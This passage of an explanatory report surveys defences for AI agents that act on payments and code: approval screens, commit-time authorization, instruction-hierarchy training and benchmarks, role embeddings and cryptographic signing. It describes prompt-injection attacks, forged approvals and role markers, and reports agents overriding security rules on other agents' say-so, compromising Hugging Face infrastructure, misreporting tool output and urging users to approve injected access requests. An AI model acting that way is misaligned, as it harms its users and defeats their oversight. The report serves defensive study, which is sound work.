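A coding agent's actions are harder to describe truthfully than payments. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) sets four conditions for an approval: the screen must derive from the real action, it must show the facts that matter for security, the agent must be unable to alter the screen or answer for the user, and only the approved action may run. A computer command can hide its effect behind several layers of code, so no program can explain every command. Weng therefore requires the software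 to label a command "uninspectable" when its effect cannot be determined, and never to present such a command as safe.

Weng's prototype flagged 90.0 percent of 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary tools and let the other 10.0 percent through without a prompt. The 10.0 percent somewhat overstates the problem, because 85 of the 133 commands it let through only wrote to temporary folders and the like. The prototype did much worse on normal use, marking 87.0 percent of 28,798 examples uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on its trusted list. A longer list would reduce interruptions but let more abuse through. The prototype also refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval, but Weng presents this as a check that the code works. Weng assumed rather than built the parts that stop an agent from acting outside the system or tampering with the screen.

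The furniture maker has an easier task, because a payment has only a few fields, and software can and should display them all. In the AgentDojo tests, when the agent described its actions honestly, a screen with only the payee and the amount let through 20 percent of attacks, compared with 6 percent for the full display. The shorter screen did worse because some of the harm lay in the fields it left out.

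A complete and truthful approval screen can still mislead if the problem arose in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only invoice totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name are correct, but neither reveals that the file breaks the user's rule.

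Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. People approved 55.0 percent of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 43.3 percent when they saw the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original rule and a full log reduced this to 32.5 percent. A screen that presented the same facts as one combined consequence had the lowest rate, 24.2 percent, but its advantage over the log screen was uncertain (an adjusted difference of −7.9 points, 95 percent interval −19.7 to +3.8).

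### Whether the approval still holds

A manager may approve a payment in the morning and withdraw the approval at noon, while the agent is still preparing the transfer. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, which checks the approval at the moment the action takes effect. For an action *a*, at least one justification J must then satisfy every condition:

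Live(J) ∧ Current(J) ∧ Ready(J) ∧ Bound(J, a) ∧ Eligible(J).

For the furniture maker, Live means nobody has withdrawn the approval, and Current means the facts behind it, such as the supplier's bank details, have not changed. Ready means any required earlier step is complete. Bound means the approval covers this exact payment, and Eligible means the process making the payment still has permission to run.

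A single justification must meet all the conditions. Suppose the manager approves version 7 of an invoice. The supplier corrects it, and the manager approves version 8 but later withdraws that approval. The approval for version 7 is still in the system. Software that checks the conditions separately finds a live approval (for version 7) and an approval that matches the current invoice (for version 8), so it pays, even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed cases.

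Simpler mismatches have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something outside the approval's scope although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change, such as a rewritten script. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and the collection does not show how often such failures happen.

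To see whether agents would notice a change themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks that allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized action:

| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could query the status |
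|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some of them. The "no signal" column partly reflects the design, since those agents had no way to learn that someone had withdrawn an approval. But the models also missed most of the changes that rereading the data would have revealed. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

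When the service itself checked the approval just before acting, no unauthorized action went through. That result was guaranteed, because the service and the grader applied the same rule. A test with LangChain, a common framework for building agents, shows the need for this check more clearly. In 23 runs, the owner changed something after the agent had requested an action, and the unmodified framework carried out all 28 pending actions without valid authority. The model had no turn between the change and the action, so even a model that always followed instructions could not have stopped them. With the check added, the system refused all 28 actions in the matching runs.

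The check can be too strict. When the policy tied an approval to the whole record, a change to a field the agent had never read led to refusals. A delay can also arise if one service keeps the approvals and another makes the payments. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation that the payment service can use once before it expires. If the reservation lasts τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, a payment can go through up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued, even if the manager withdraws the approval in between. A shorter τ shortens this delay but causes more reservations for legitimate payments to expire unused.

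### A real click that the user never intended

In the hardest case, every record of the approval is genuine. A browser agent works inside its user's signed-in session, so a website treats the agent's click as the user's own. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 to do routine work such as summarising a page. A note on the page told the agent that the job included approving an access request or registering an outside address for account data. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs. A check on who sent the request would have passed, because the session was valid and the agent pressed the real button.

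As a remedy, Hossen gave the service a list of what the user's task had authorized, fixed before the agent read any page. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agents still sent the request and the service rejected it. The service accepted the action in all 73 runs where the task named it. A correct list guaranteed the rejections, because an attack task authorized nothing. However, in 49 of the 53 blocked access-request runs, the agent's final answer advised its reader to approve the access. A user who followed that advice would give a real approval based on a false description.

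The check also depends on how precisely people state their tasks. A clerk who asks the payment agent to "pay this week's invoices" names no payee or amount, so under Hossen's rule the bank would reject every payment, even legitimate ones. The clerk would have to list the payments, or the company would have to compile the list from its own order records before the agent opens any email.

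## Training models to rank sources by trust

An ordinary email from a supplier is harder to check than a payment. The sender may ask the company to quote a new reference number, return a damaged pallet and use a different bank account from now on. All three instructions come from outside the company, but a useful mail agent should act on the first, probably forward the second and refuse the third.

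If the clerk forwards the email and asks the agent to deal with it, the supplier's requests carry some of the clerk's authority. The clerk would want the agent to send a missing document but not to change the account number, and no one writes those limits down in advance. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gives a case that no ranking of roles can settle. A company may tell its agent to obey an authenticated permission checker, whose decisions arrive as tool results. A document containing a fake decision also arrives as a tool result, but it has no authority. To tell them apart, the agent has to understand what the company delegated.

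Too much suspicion also blocks legitimate work. The Validator that Safin and colleagues tested refused about half of the legitimate tasks after it read a forged approval. Every company also has to write its own rules, whereas a model keeps its training even in applications whose developers never thought about the problem.

Models need judgment even when no one has forged anything. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages. The messages did come from other agents, so checking the sender would not have flagged them.

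### From marked text to trained preferences

In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy as a training method. They wrote examples to train a model to follow lower-ranking messages that agreed with higher-ranking ones and ignore those that conflicted. A month earlier, researchers at Microsoft had proposed spotlighting, which needs no training. Software marks the untrusted text throughout, for instance by putting a special character between its words, and the prompt includes an instruction not to obey marked text.

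StruQ, also from 2024, puts the instruction and the data in separate channels marked by reserved delimiters, removes any copies of those delimiters from the data, and trains the model to ignore commands in the data channel. Its successor, SecAlign, gives the model two answers to each poisoned input and trains it to prefer the one that serves the user over the one that serves the attacker. These early methods mostly used two trust levels, trusted and untrusted, and attacks that their designers had written in advance. Later training sets have more levels and attacks that change as the model improves.

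### How IH-Challenge trains a model

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways this training can go wrong. A model may fail a test because the task was too hard, not because it misjudged the ranking. If another model grades the answers, the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. A model can also score well by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues designed the IH-Challenge dataset to avoid all three problems.

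Each task starts as a skeleton with a higher-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message and a short Python program that grades the answer. The instruction is easy to follow, such as "reply only in valid JSON" or "never reveal this PIN", so the program can check the answer exactly, whatever message later fills the slot. A language model writes the skeletons, along with sample answers that should pass or fail. The researchers keep a skeleton only if its grader sorts these samples correctly, and then review it by hand.

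During training, a second model writes the message that fills the slot. This attacker has no safety guardrails, and its weights never change. It tests a message on the current version of the model being trained, reads the grader's verdict and revises the message, repeating this until it stops or runs out of attempts. The attacks still become harder over time because the model being trained keeps improving, and the attacker has to find messages that work on it.

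The model in training then answers the finished prompt several times. Reinforcement learning makes the answers that the grader passed more likely and the others less likely. The researchers also mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so that the model keeps those skills.

To discourage blanket refusal, one group of tasks contains harmless requests that the attacker rewrites to look forbidden. In one of these tasks, the system message gives a password and states that it is not confidential, so a model that refuses to reveal it fails.

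### What the training changed

Guo and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5-Mini, a model from 2025, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. The separate results are less even than the average:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
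|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests answered, IH-Challenge | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests answered, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

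The first two rows matter most to the furniture maker, because text from strangers reaches it through tool results. The perfect score on the internal test does not show that the problem is solved, because the test is a fixed set of attacks similar to one that OpenAI had demonstrated on its ChatGPT Atlas browser. GPT-5-Mini gained three points on the public test, where it had less room to improve.

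The controls show that the model did not become safer simply by refusing more. After training, it answered all the harmless IH-Challenge requests, though it had trained on very similar ones, and its results hardly changed on TensorTrust, an outside set. Choosing a model by robustness alone would have favored a worse one. Training without the tasks that punish refusal raised robustness slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but lowered the average score on harmless requests from 95.0 to 83.1 percent and helpfulness on safety-related requests from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

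The training somewhat reduced general quality, although OpenAI's announcement puts the results under the heading "No capability regressions". The win rate against o1 fell by five points, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on science and mathematics held steady.

The trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, was also much better than GPT-5-Mini at resisting one kind of forged signal, a fake system message that gave the attacker authority. Guo and colleagues had held this attack back from training, so the model can learn to reject a false claim of authority that it was not trained on, at least when the underlying task is familiar.

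### Attackers who can try again

A fixed list of attacks does not adapt to the model's responses, so Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people across the United States to attack it. Each person worked on ten combinations of model and task type and could revise an attack after seeing it fail. Those who broke a combination shared a bounty, usually $510.

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks broken | Successful attempts |
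|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with a monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The trained model held up better even though people spent longer attacking it. The monitor in the last row is a second copy of the model that checks each answer for violations of the hierarchy. These are good results against attacks that no one had written in advance, but the tasks were the same 19 types as in training.

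In another test, the researchers froze GPT-5-Mini-R and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker seldom succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed throughout training, more slowly when the monitor was on. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that scores from a fixed list of attacks give a false sense of security because a real attacker can adapt to the model.

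### IH-Benchmark: instructions from users and from tools

McCauley and colleagues, at the security company HiddenLayer, published their benchmark in July 2026. It has 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions and 365 without, and they ran each scenario five times on 32 model configurations. In one half of the benchmark, the user asks for something that the system message forbids. In the other half, the user makes a legitimate request and the conflicting instruction arrives in a tool result, such as an email, a web page or a product description. Some of these scenarios use simulated coding, retail and health-support agents, which choose their own tool calls.

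A model passes if it keeps to the higher-ranking requirement. The average pass rate was 84.6 percent for conflicts between system and user, but only 69.6 percent for those between user and tool. Here are some of the models, with two ways of presenting the instruction in the tool result:

| Model | System over user | User over tool | Tool: plain instruction | Tool: fake boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
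| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.6% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 95.8% | 91.8% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 75.4% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 50.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 75.4% | 69.6% |

Grok 4.20 usually obeyed the system message over the user, but it followed many instructions that third parties had placed in tool results. Developers should therefore test both behaviors.

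The last column shows the benchmark's test of a forged signal, which adds formatting that makes the instruction seem separate from the surrounding data. This lowered the average pass rate by 5.8 points, a modest effect compared with the gains from forged markers in *ChatInject*, perhaps because the plain instructions already succeeded so often and the formatting was not fitted to each model's template. Adding an explicit request to pause the user's task lowered the average to 64.0 percent. Grok 4.20 again showed the opposite pattern, resisting these more elaborate versions better than the plain one.

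Models also protected some requirements much better than others. In the tool half, the average pass rate was 94.0 percent when the instruction was to close other customers' support tickets, but 45.4 percent when it was to misreport what the tool had returned. Models also followed instructions about the form of the answer, such as its language, about half the time. A mail agent with these pass rates would probably refuse to tamper with other suppliers' records but might still give the clerk a false invoice total. McCauley and colleagues can't rule out that developers had trained some models against the more obviously harmful actions, which would explain part of the difference.

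On average, a warning in the system message raised the pass rate in the tool half from 63.4 percent to 69.3 percent when it was short and 76.2 percent when it was detailed. But the benefit depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6 to 35.2 percent. The furniture maker could easily try a warning, but it would have to measure the result on its own model.

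Most passing answers did the user's task instead of just refusing. In a sample of 10,000 from the tool half, 79.0 percent fully completed the task and another 16.8 percent substantially completed it.

Even Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score, depends on the software to assign roles correctly, and OpenClaw failed to do so for strangers in group chats.

### Training on conflicts between whole tasks

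Chen and colleagues, mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, identify a gap in the existing training data. They divide a task into goals, which define what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how. "Summarise this paper" is a goal and "in three bullets" is a constraint. Neither IH-Challenge nor NVIDIA's own HieraSuite dataset includes conflicts between two goals, but many injections create them. For example, the clerk asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to send a file somewhere.

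In their study of October 2026, the researchers filled the gap with exercises that no real user would set. They collected 99 instructions for processing text, such as reversing it or putting it in capitals, each with a program that does the same thing. The system message then contains an instruction to transform the user's message, and the user's message contains an instruction to transform the system message. If Tᵢ is the system's operation, Tⱼ the user's, s the system message and u the user message, the right and wrong answers are

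y⁺ = Tᵢ(u) and y⁻ = Tⱼ(s).

The 99 instructions form 99 × 98 = 9,702 ordered pairs. The researchers removed 158 pairs with empty or identical answers, which left 9,544 training examples. The programs computed both answers in each example.

They trained two small open-weight models with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. For each example, the method reduces

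−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]),

where r(y) is the logarithm of the new model's probability of answer y divided by the original model's, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β = 0.1 controls how closely the new model stays to the original.

Chen and colleagues separated resistance from general ability by dividing each model's score under conflict by its score on comparable tasks without conflict. A model that completes 80 percent of tasks normally and 60 percent under conflict has a conflict resistance rate of 75 percent. Across four benchmarks, including IH-Benchmark, training raised this rate by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Adding the exercises to a subset of HieraSuite raised the rate by 18.0 and 10.5 points, respectively, compared with training on that subset alone. Average performance on tasks without a conflict changed by less than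 two points in every comparison.

The models also improved on tool results and in other languages, although all the training exercises were in English and had only a system message and a user message. In one IH-Benchmark case, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command it had found in a project's README file. The trained version summarised the project and asked the user before running anything.

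These exercises are often hard, which breaks one of the IH-Challenge design rules. Before training, six models gave the exact right answer only 9.7 to 55.0 percent of the time. When an answer matched neither target, most models had usually chosen the right instruction but carried it out incorrectly. The transfer suggests that this kind of training can work with hard tasks if the wrong answer in each pair always obeys the wrong message.

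Some models also scored above 100 percent in a few categories, which means they did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues consider this overdefence and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts. They did not test the trained models against attackers who adapt.

### Marking the source inside the model

The training methods so far all leave the model to work out each passage's role from role markers and other cues in the text. Role embeddings supply it directly. Instructional Segment Embedding, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a second vector to each token's usual one to represent its role:

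xₜ = E(tokenₜ) + S(roleₜ).

E is the usual table of token vectors, and S is a small table with one learned vector for each role. The application supplies the role, so nothing a stranger types can change it. A word in an email has the tool role's vector even if its sentence looks like a new request from the clerk. Unlike a role marker, this signal is present at every token.

ASIDE, a similar method from 2025, adds no learned table. It rotates the vectors of all data tokens by a fixed angle, so the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. A third method, Augmented Intermediate Representations, adds the role's vector again at each layer in case the signal fades as it passes through the model.

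Wu and colleagues reported better resistance to injection than with delimiters alone. ASIDE reported that its models separated instructions from data more clearly, and resisted some injections better, even without training on attacks. Both teams tested open-weight models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Models have to be trained to use the new signal, so the furniture maker could not simply add it to a model it rents.

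Role embeddings are attractive because Ye and colleagues found, using role probes, that style can outweigh role markers in a model's hidden states. An embedding makes the role signal harder to forge, but a model could still learn to give style more weight. The embedding is also only as precise as the application's labels. If the mail tool labels an entire email as one tool result, the genuine sender field and the stranger's forged one get the same vector, so agent data injection could still work.

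Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use the application's labels without training the model at all. At each step, a model combines information from earlier tokens, giving each a weight αₜ and a vector vₜ. Their method, V-Steer, finds the parts of the model where the lower-ranking passage has more influence on the next word than the higher-ranking one. It then multiplies the vectors of the higher-ranking passage by 1 + γ₊ and those of the other by 1 − γ₋, which changes their shares of the sum

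Σ αₜvₜ.

In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, the model followed the system message in 4.9 percent of conflicts. An emphatic reminder in the prompt raised this to 31.7 percent, and V-Steer raised it to 92.0 percent. V-Steer requires access to the model's internals and must be given the two passages that conflict. These are easy to identify in a benchmark, but the mail agent isn't told in advance which sentence of which email is an attack.

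Zeng and colleagues also tested a typed claim of authority. They put two conflicting requirements in one user message and attributed one to a senior person, such as a chief executive, and the other to an intern. Llama-3.1-70B followed the senior person's version in 42.5 percent of the simpler cases. That fell to 15.9 percent when V-Steer was set to favour the intern. V-Steer enforces whatever ranking the software gives it, so someone still has to decide which passage should rank higher.

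### Attack patterns or source judgment?

Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly resist injections by recognising them. If so, hierarchy training might teach a model to recognise more attacks without teaching it anything about where text comes from. The training experiment by Edelman and colleagues suggests this, because resistance to imitation markers did not carry over to misleading text.

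The goal-goal study is the best evidence against this view. Its training data contains none of the usual attacks and no tool results, so the models cannot have memorised what a poisoned email looks like. Each operation appears about as often on the winning side as on the losing side, so they cannot have learned that certain operations are forbidden either. GPT-5-Mini-R also resisted most of the new attacks written by human red-teamers, which supports the same conclusion.

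However, a model could learn to rely on either of two shortcuts in the exercises, because the winning instruction always refers to "the user message" and always comes first. Relying on the phrase cannot explain gains on benchmarks that lack it. Relying on position might, because higher-ranking text usually comes first in those benchmarks too, and Ye and colleagues found that position affects which role a model infers. A better test would keep the text and its position the same and change only the role that the software assigns.

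Two separate skills would explain these results. Training seems to teach models a fairly general habit of following the higher-ranking message when messages conflict, and this habit carries over to new tasks. It does much less to help them notice when a passage has the wrong rank, whether that rank was assigned to the passage or claimed in its text. Hierarchy training is therefore useful against a supplier who openly tells the mail agent to ignore the clerk, but less useful against one whose email imitates the clerk's writing.

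### What developers publish about recent models

Companies report low failure rates for their own models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's updated results from August 2026 show that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on Sol, and 3.32 and 2.94 percent of the time on the other two models in the family, Terra and Luna.

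In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the document, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

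Google has described its method in more detail than its results for recent models. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) is about Gemini 2.5. The accompanying paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describes automated attacks that adapt to the model and run continuously against successive versions.

These results are all for predecessors of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so they are only a rough guide to the current models. An overall average also does not show how often an attack worked because it forged a role marker, a sender or an approval. The research papers are more informative on this point. Edelman and colleagues tested forged user requests on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, and these succeeded far more often than the developers' averages would suggest, although the tasks and models differ.

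Even a low rate per attempt can be too high for an open mailbox. If each email had an independent 3.77 percent chance of success, a stranger who sent 20 would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0377)²⁰ ≈ 54 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one version of an attack will probably resist a similar one. But persistence still helps attackers. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that, by Anthropic's own figures, persistent attackers got past the company's defences more than half the time.

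## Signatures and other proofs of origin

An attacker who keeps trying can eventually get past a trained model, but repeated attempts don't help against a cryptographic check. The furniture maker's approval system can attach to each approval a code that nobody can compute without a secret key. A program can then check payments before they reach the bank and refuse any that lack a correct code.

The code proves only that someone with the key produced exactly these characters, not that they are true.

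### Codes and signatures

Message authentication codes and digital signatures both use a hash function H, which turns text of any length into a short digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest alone is not evidence of who wrote the text.

A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key *k* that the sender and the checker share. The most common kind is HMAC:

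HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ a) ‖ H((k ⊕ b) ‖ m)).

Here *m* is the message, ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ combines the key's bits with the fixed public constants *a* and *b*. The output is the tag. The checker recomputes the tag from the message it received and compares it with the tag sent alongside. HMAC hashes twice because with the simpler H(k ‖ m), someone who had seen one valid SHA-256 tag could compute another for the same message with extra text on the end, without knowing *k*.

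Whoever can check a MAC can also produce one. If the payment program holds *k* to check the manager's approvals, an attacker who takes over that program can forge new ones. A digital signature avoids this with a pair of keys. The manager's phone signs with a private key, and the program checks with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. Someone must still keep a trustworthy list of public keys and their owners, so that the program uses the manager's key and not an attacker's.

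### A payment with a tag

Suppose the manager approves a payment to the timber supplier, and the approval system computes a tag over six fields. All the values are invented:

m = (invoice 118, pay, account ending 4417, €3,400.00, 7q2m9x, Friday 17:00)

t = HMAC(k, m) = 5d0e…81c7

The fields are the task, the action, the recipient, the amount, a nonce and an expiry time. Before paying, the checking program recomputes the tag, looks for the nonce in its list of used nonces and compares the expiry time with the clock.

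| What reaches the program | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The original, on Thursday | Pay | The tag matches, the nonce is new and the time is valid |
| Amount changed to €8,400.00 | Refuse | The tag no longer matches |
| Recipient changed to another account | Refuse | The tag no longer matches |
| Task changed to invoice 119 | Refuse | The tag no longer matches |
| Fresh nonce or later expiry written into a copy | Refuse | The tag no longer matches |
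| Exact copy, after the payment | Refuse | The nonce is on the list |
| Exact copy, first delivered on Saturday | Refuse | The approval has expired |
| The original, after the manager withdrew it | Pay | Nothing in the message records the withdrawal |
| New message from someone who stole *k* | Pay | The tag is correct |

The software needs a standard form that keeps the fields apart. If it ran them together, an amount of 340 followed by the nonce 07q2 would give the same characters, and therefore the same tag, as an amount of 3400 followed by the nonce 7q2. It also has to check and record the nonce in a single step, or two copies of a message that arrive together could both pass. The tag protects only the fields it covers, so if it left out the currency, an attacker could change euros to pounds.

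A language model cannot verify an HMAC tag by reading the message. Even for a short message, HMAC with SHA-256 takes at least 256 rounds of exact arithmetic, and one wrong bit gives an unrelated tag. A model that reads an approval and reports that its tag is valid is guessing from how the approval looks. To compute the tag, the model would need the secret key *k* in its context, where an attacker could try to extract it with an injected instruction.

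The model can call a program to check a signature, but the program also has to act on the result. In *Did I Catch Claude Cheating?*, a user describes giving Claude a script that verified signatures. When the script reported a malformed signature, Claude tried to correct the message. This is a single anecdote, and the cause was an encoding error, not an attack. Still, a payment system should not let the model decide what to do when a check fails.

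A correct tag also does not prove that the sender is allowed to make the request. AttestMCP, a design in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), authenticates each tool request with an HMAC and uses a separate table to list the tools and arguments that the session allows. The agent has no operation for adding to the table.

### Signed prompts and histories

An approval has a few fixed fields. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signing to the instructions that an agent writes for itself as it works. Their "authenticated prompt" is

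P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ),

where σ is the agent's signature over the other fields. When a clerk asks for this week's invoices, the clerk's request is the root. The agent derives a new prompt from it, such as a search of the mailbox, and the new prompt includes the text and signature of both its parent and the root.

Each prompt also has a policy with a set A of allowed resources and a set D of forbidden ones. A derived prompt gets

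A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_company

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_company.

Permissions can therefore shrink along the chain but never grow. If the clerk's request does not cover changes to supplier records, no later prompt can authorize them, whatever the agent has read in between.

For the agent's history, Rajagopalan and Rao use a hash chain. After each step, the software computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result),

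where σ is now the signature on the request that produced the result. Changing an old entry changes every later digest. Each request also includes the current sequence number, so a copy of an earlier request fails. This would help against someone who edits the stored record to add a comparison that never took place.

A signed chain would not help against a hostile email. The email arrives through a properly signed mailbox search, so the chain records it as a legitimate result. If the email causes the mail agent to write a prompt that forwards the supplier list, the agent signs that prompt with its own key and the signature is valid. Only the policy can stop the forwarding, and only if someone thought to forbid it. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

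### The reported 100 percent detection

Rajagopalan and Rao report 100 percent detection of attacks, zero false positives and an overhead of 1.8 percent. They sort attacks into six categories: injected commands, disguised commands, rephrased requests, poisoned history, chains of harmless-looking tool calls, and replays. They describe one representative attack for each category. They don't say how many attempts they made or how many legitimate requests they tested, and they promise the full evaluation "upon acceptance".

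The percentages mean little without the number of attacks and legitimate requests tested. In a test of six independent attacks, a method that misses 39 percent of attacks would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all six, since 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. Similarly, zero false positives is much weaker evidence if the test included three legitimate requests than if it included three thousand.

Ordinary rules also provide much of the protection in the examples. In the injection example, a document contains an instruction to search a credentials file, and the first defence blocks the search because the file's name matches a forbidden pattern. That rule would work without signatures, but it would not protect the furniture maker from a payment to the wrong account, because the agent is meant to pay suppliers. To catch rephrased requests, the system uses a model or similar scorer to judge how far an action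 has drifted from the original request, and an attacker could learn to influence that judgment.

The paper doesn't describe attackers who tried again after seeing an attempt fail. Its threat model assumes that attackers know the tools and policies, and that the key registry and model provider are not compromised. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the method is built on a platform of the same name. The proof that permissions can only shrink holds regardless of who wrote it, provided that every action passes through the check, but the detection rate is reported by the developer and based on a handful of examples.

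### Tagged prompts

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lighter scheme. Software wraps each user message and tool result in a labelled boundary with an integrity hash, computed from details such as the text and its origin. A program can reject a message whose hash does not match. The prompt also includes rules for the model to treat the wrapped material as untrusted.

They compare the hashes to HMAC-signed requests, but their description does not mention a secret key. Without a key, anyone who knows how the hashes are computed could produce a matching one for a new message, so the hash would detect accidental damage and careless edits but not a competent forgery.

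In one of Neelou and colleagues' use cases, which resembles the furniture maker's problem, an invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account with an attacker's. In their table of controls, the hashes provide a record for later investigation, while the agent's read-only access or a person's confirmation of bank details stops the payment. They report no experiments and acknowledge that models may interpret the rules differently.

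### Claims that a server can check

An agent usually gives a reason for an action, but a fluent reason can keep people from noticing that the recipient is wrong. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires the agent to state its reason as a form with fixed fields, such as the tool, the recipient, the maximum amount and any untrusted material it relied on. A server compares each field with its own records. The form also contains digests of the current request, policy and payment, so an old form becomes invalid if any of them changes.

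For amounts, the server requires

payment ≤ claim ≤ request.

If the clerk authorized up to €5,000, the agent may claim that it needs up to €4,000 and then pay €3,400. A claim of €6,000 fails because it exceeds what the clerk authorized, and a payment of €4,500 fails because it exceeds the agent's claim.

The server allows the action, sends it to a person or denies it. With these ordered from least to most strict, the final decision is

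d = max(d_permissions, d_claim, d_effects).

No signature proves the agent's claim here. The server relies on facts that the agent cannot edit, and the claim can only count against the agent, so a good explanation can never loosen another control.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. A system that accepted any written reason allowed 62.5 percent of the 96. This fell to 57.3 percent when the system checked the form's layout, 36.5 percent when it compared the form with the payment, and zero with the full check. The same team wrote the scenarios, the rules and the expected answers, so the zero shows that the program follows its rules. It is weak evidence about attacks that the rules do not anticipate, and nobody tried to adapt attacks to the rules. An existing rule for risky tools had already sent all 12 attacks taken from AgentDojo to a person, and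 the new check denied them instead. Both researchers disclose that they work with Accentrust, which maintains related software.

Another practical drawback of the forms is that a weak model may fill them in badly. In tests from July 2026, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B filled them in well enough to get the expected decision in all 24 first attempts. Nemotron 3 Nano did so in seven. A badly completed form goes to a person for review, so with a weak model the clerk could end up reviewing most of the legitimate payments.

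### Identity between agents and tools

If the furniture maker's agents deal with a supplier's agent, they need to know whose agent it is. Agent2Agent, a protocol for such exchanges, reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file listing its address, abilities and accepted login methods. Someone who substitutes a false card can redirect the furniture maker's requests to another server.

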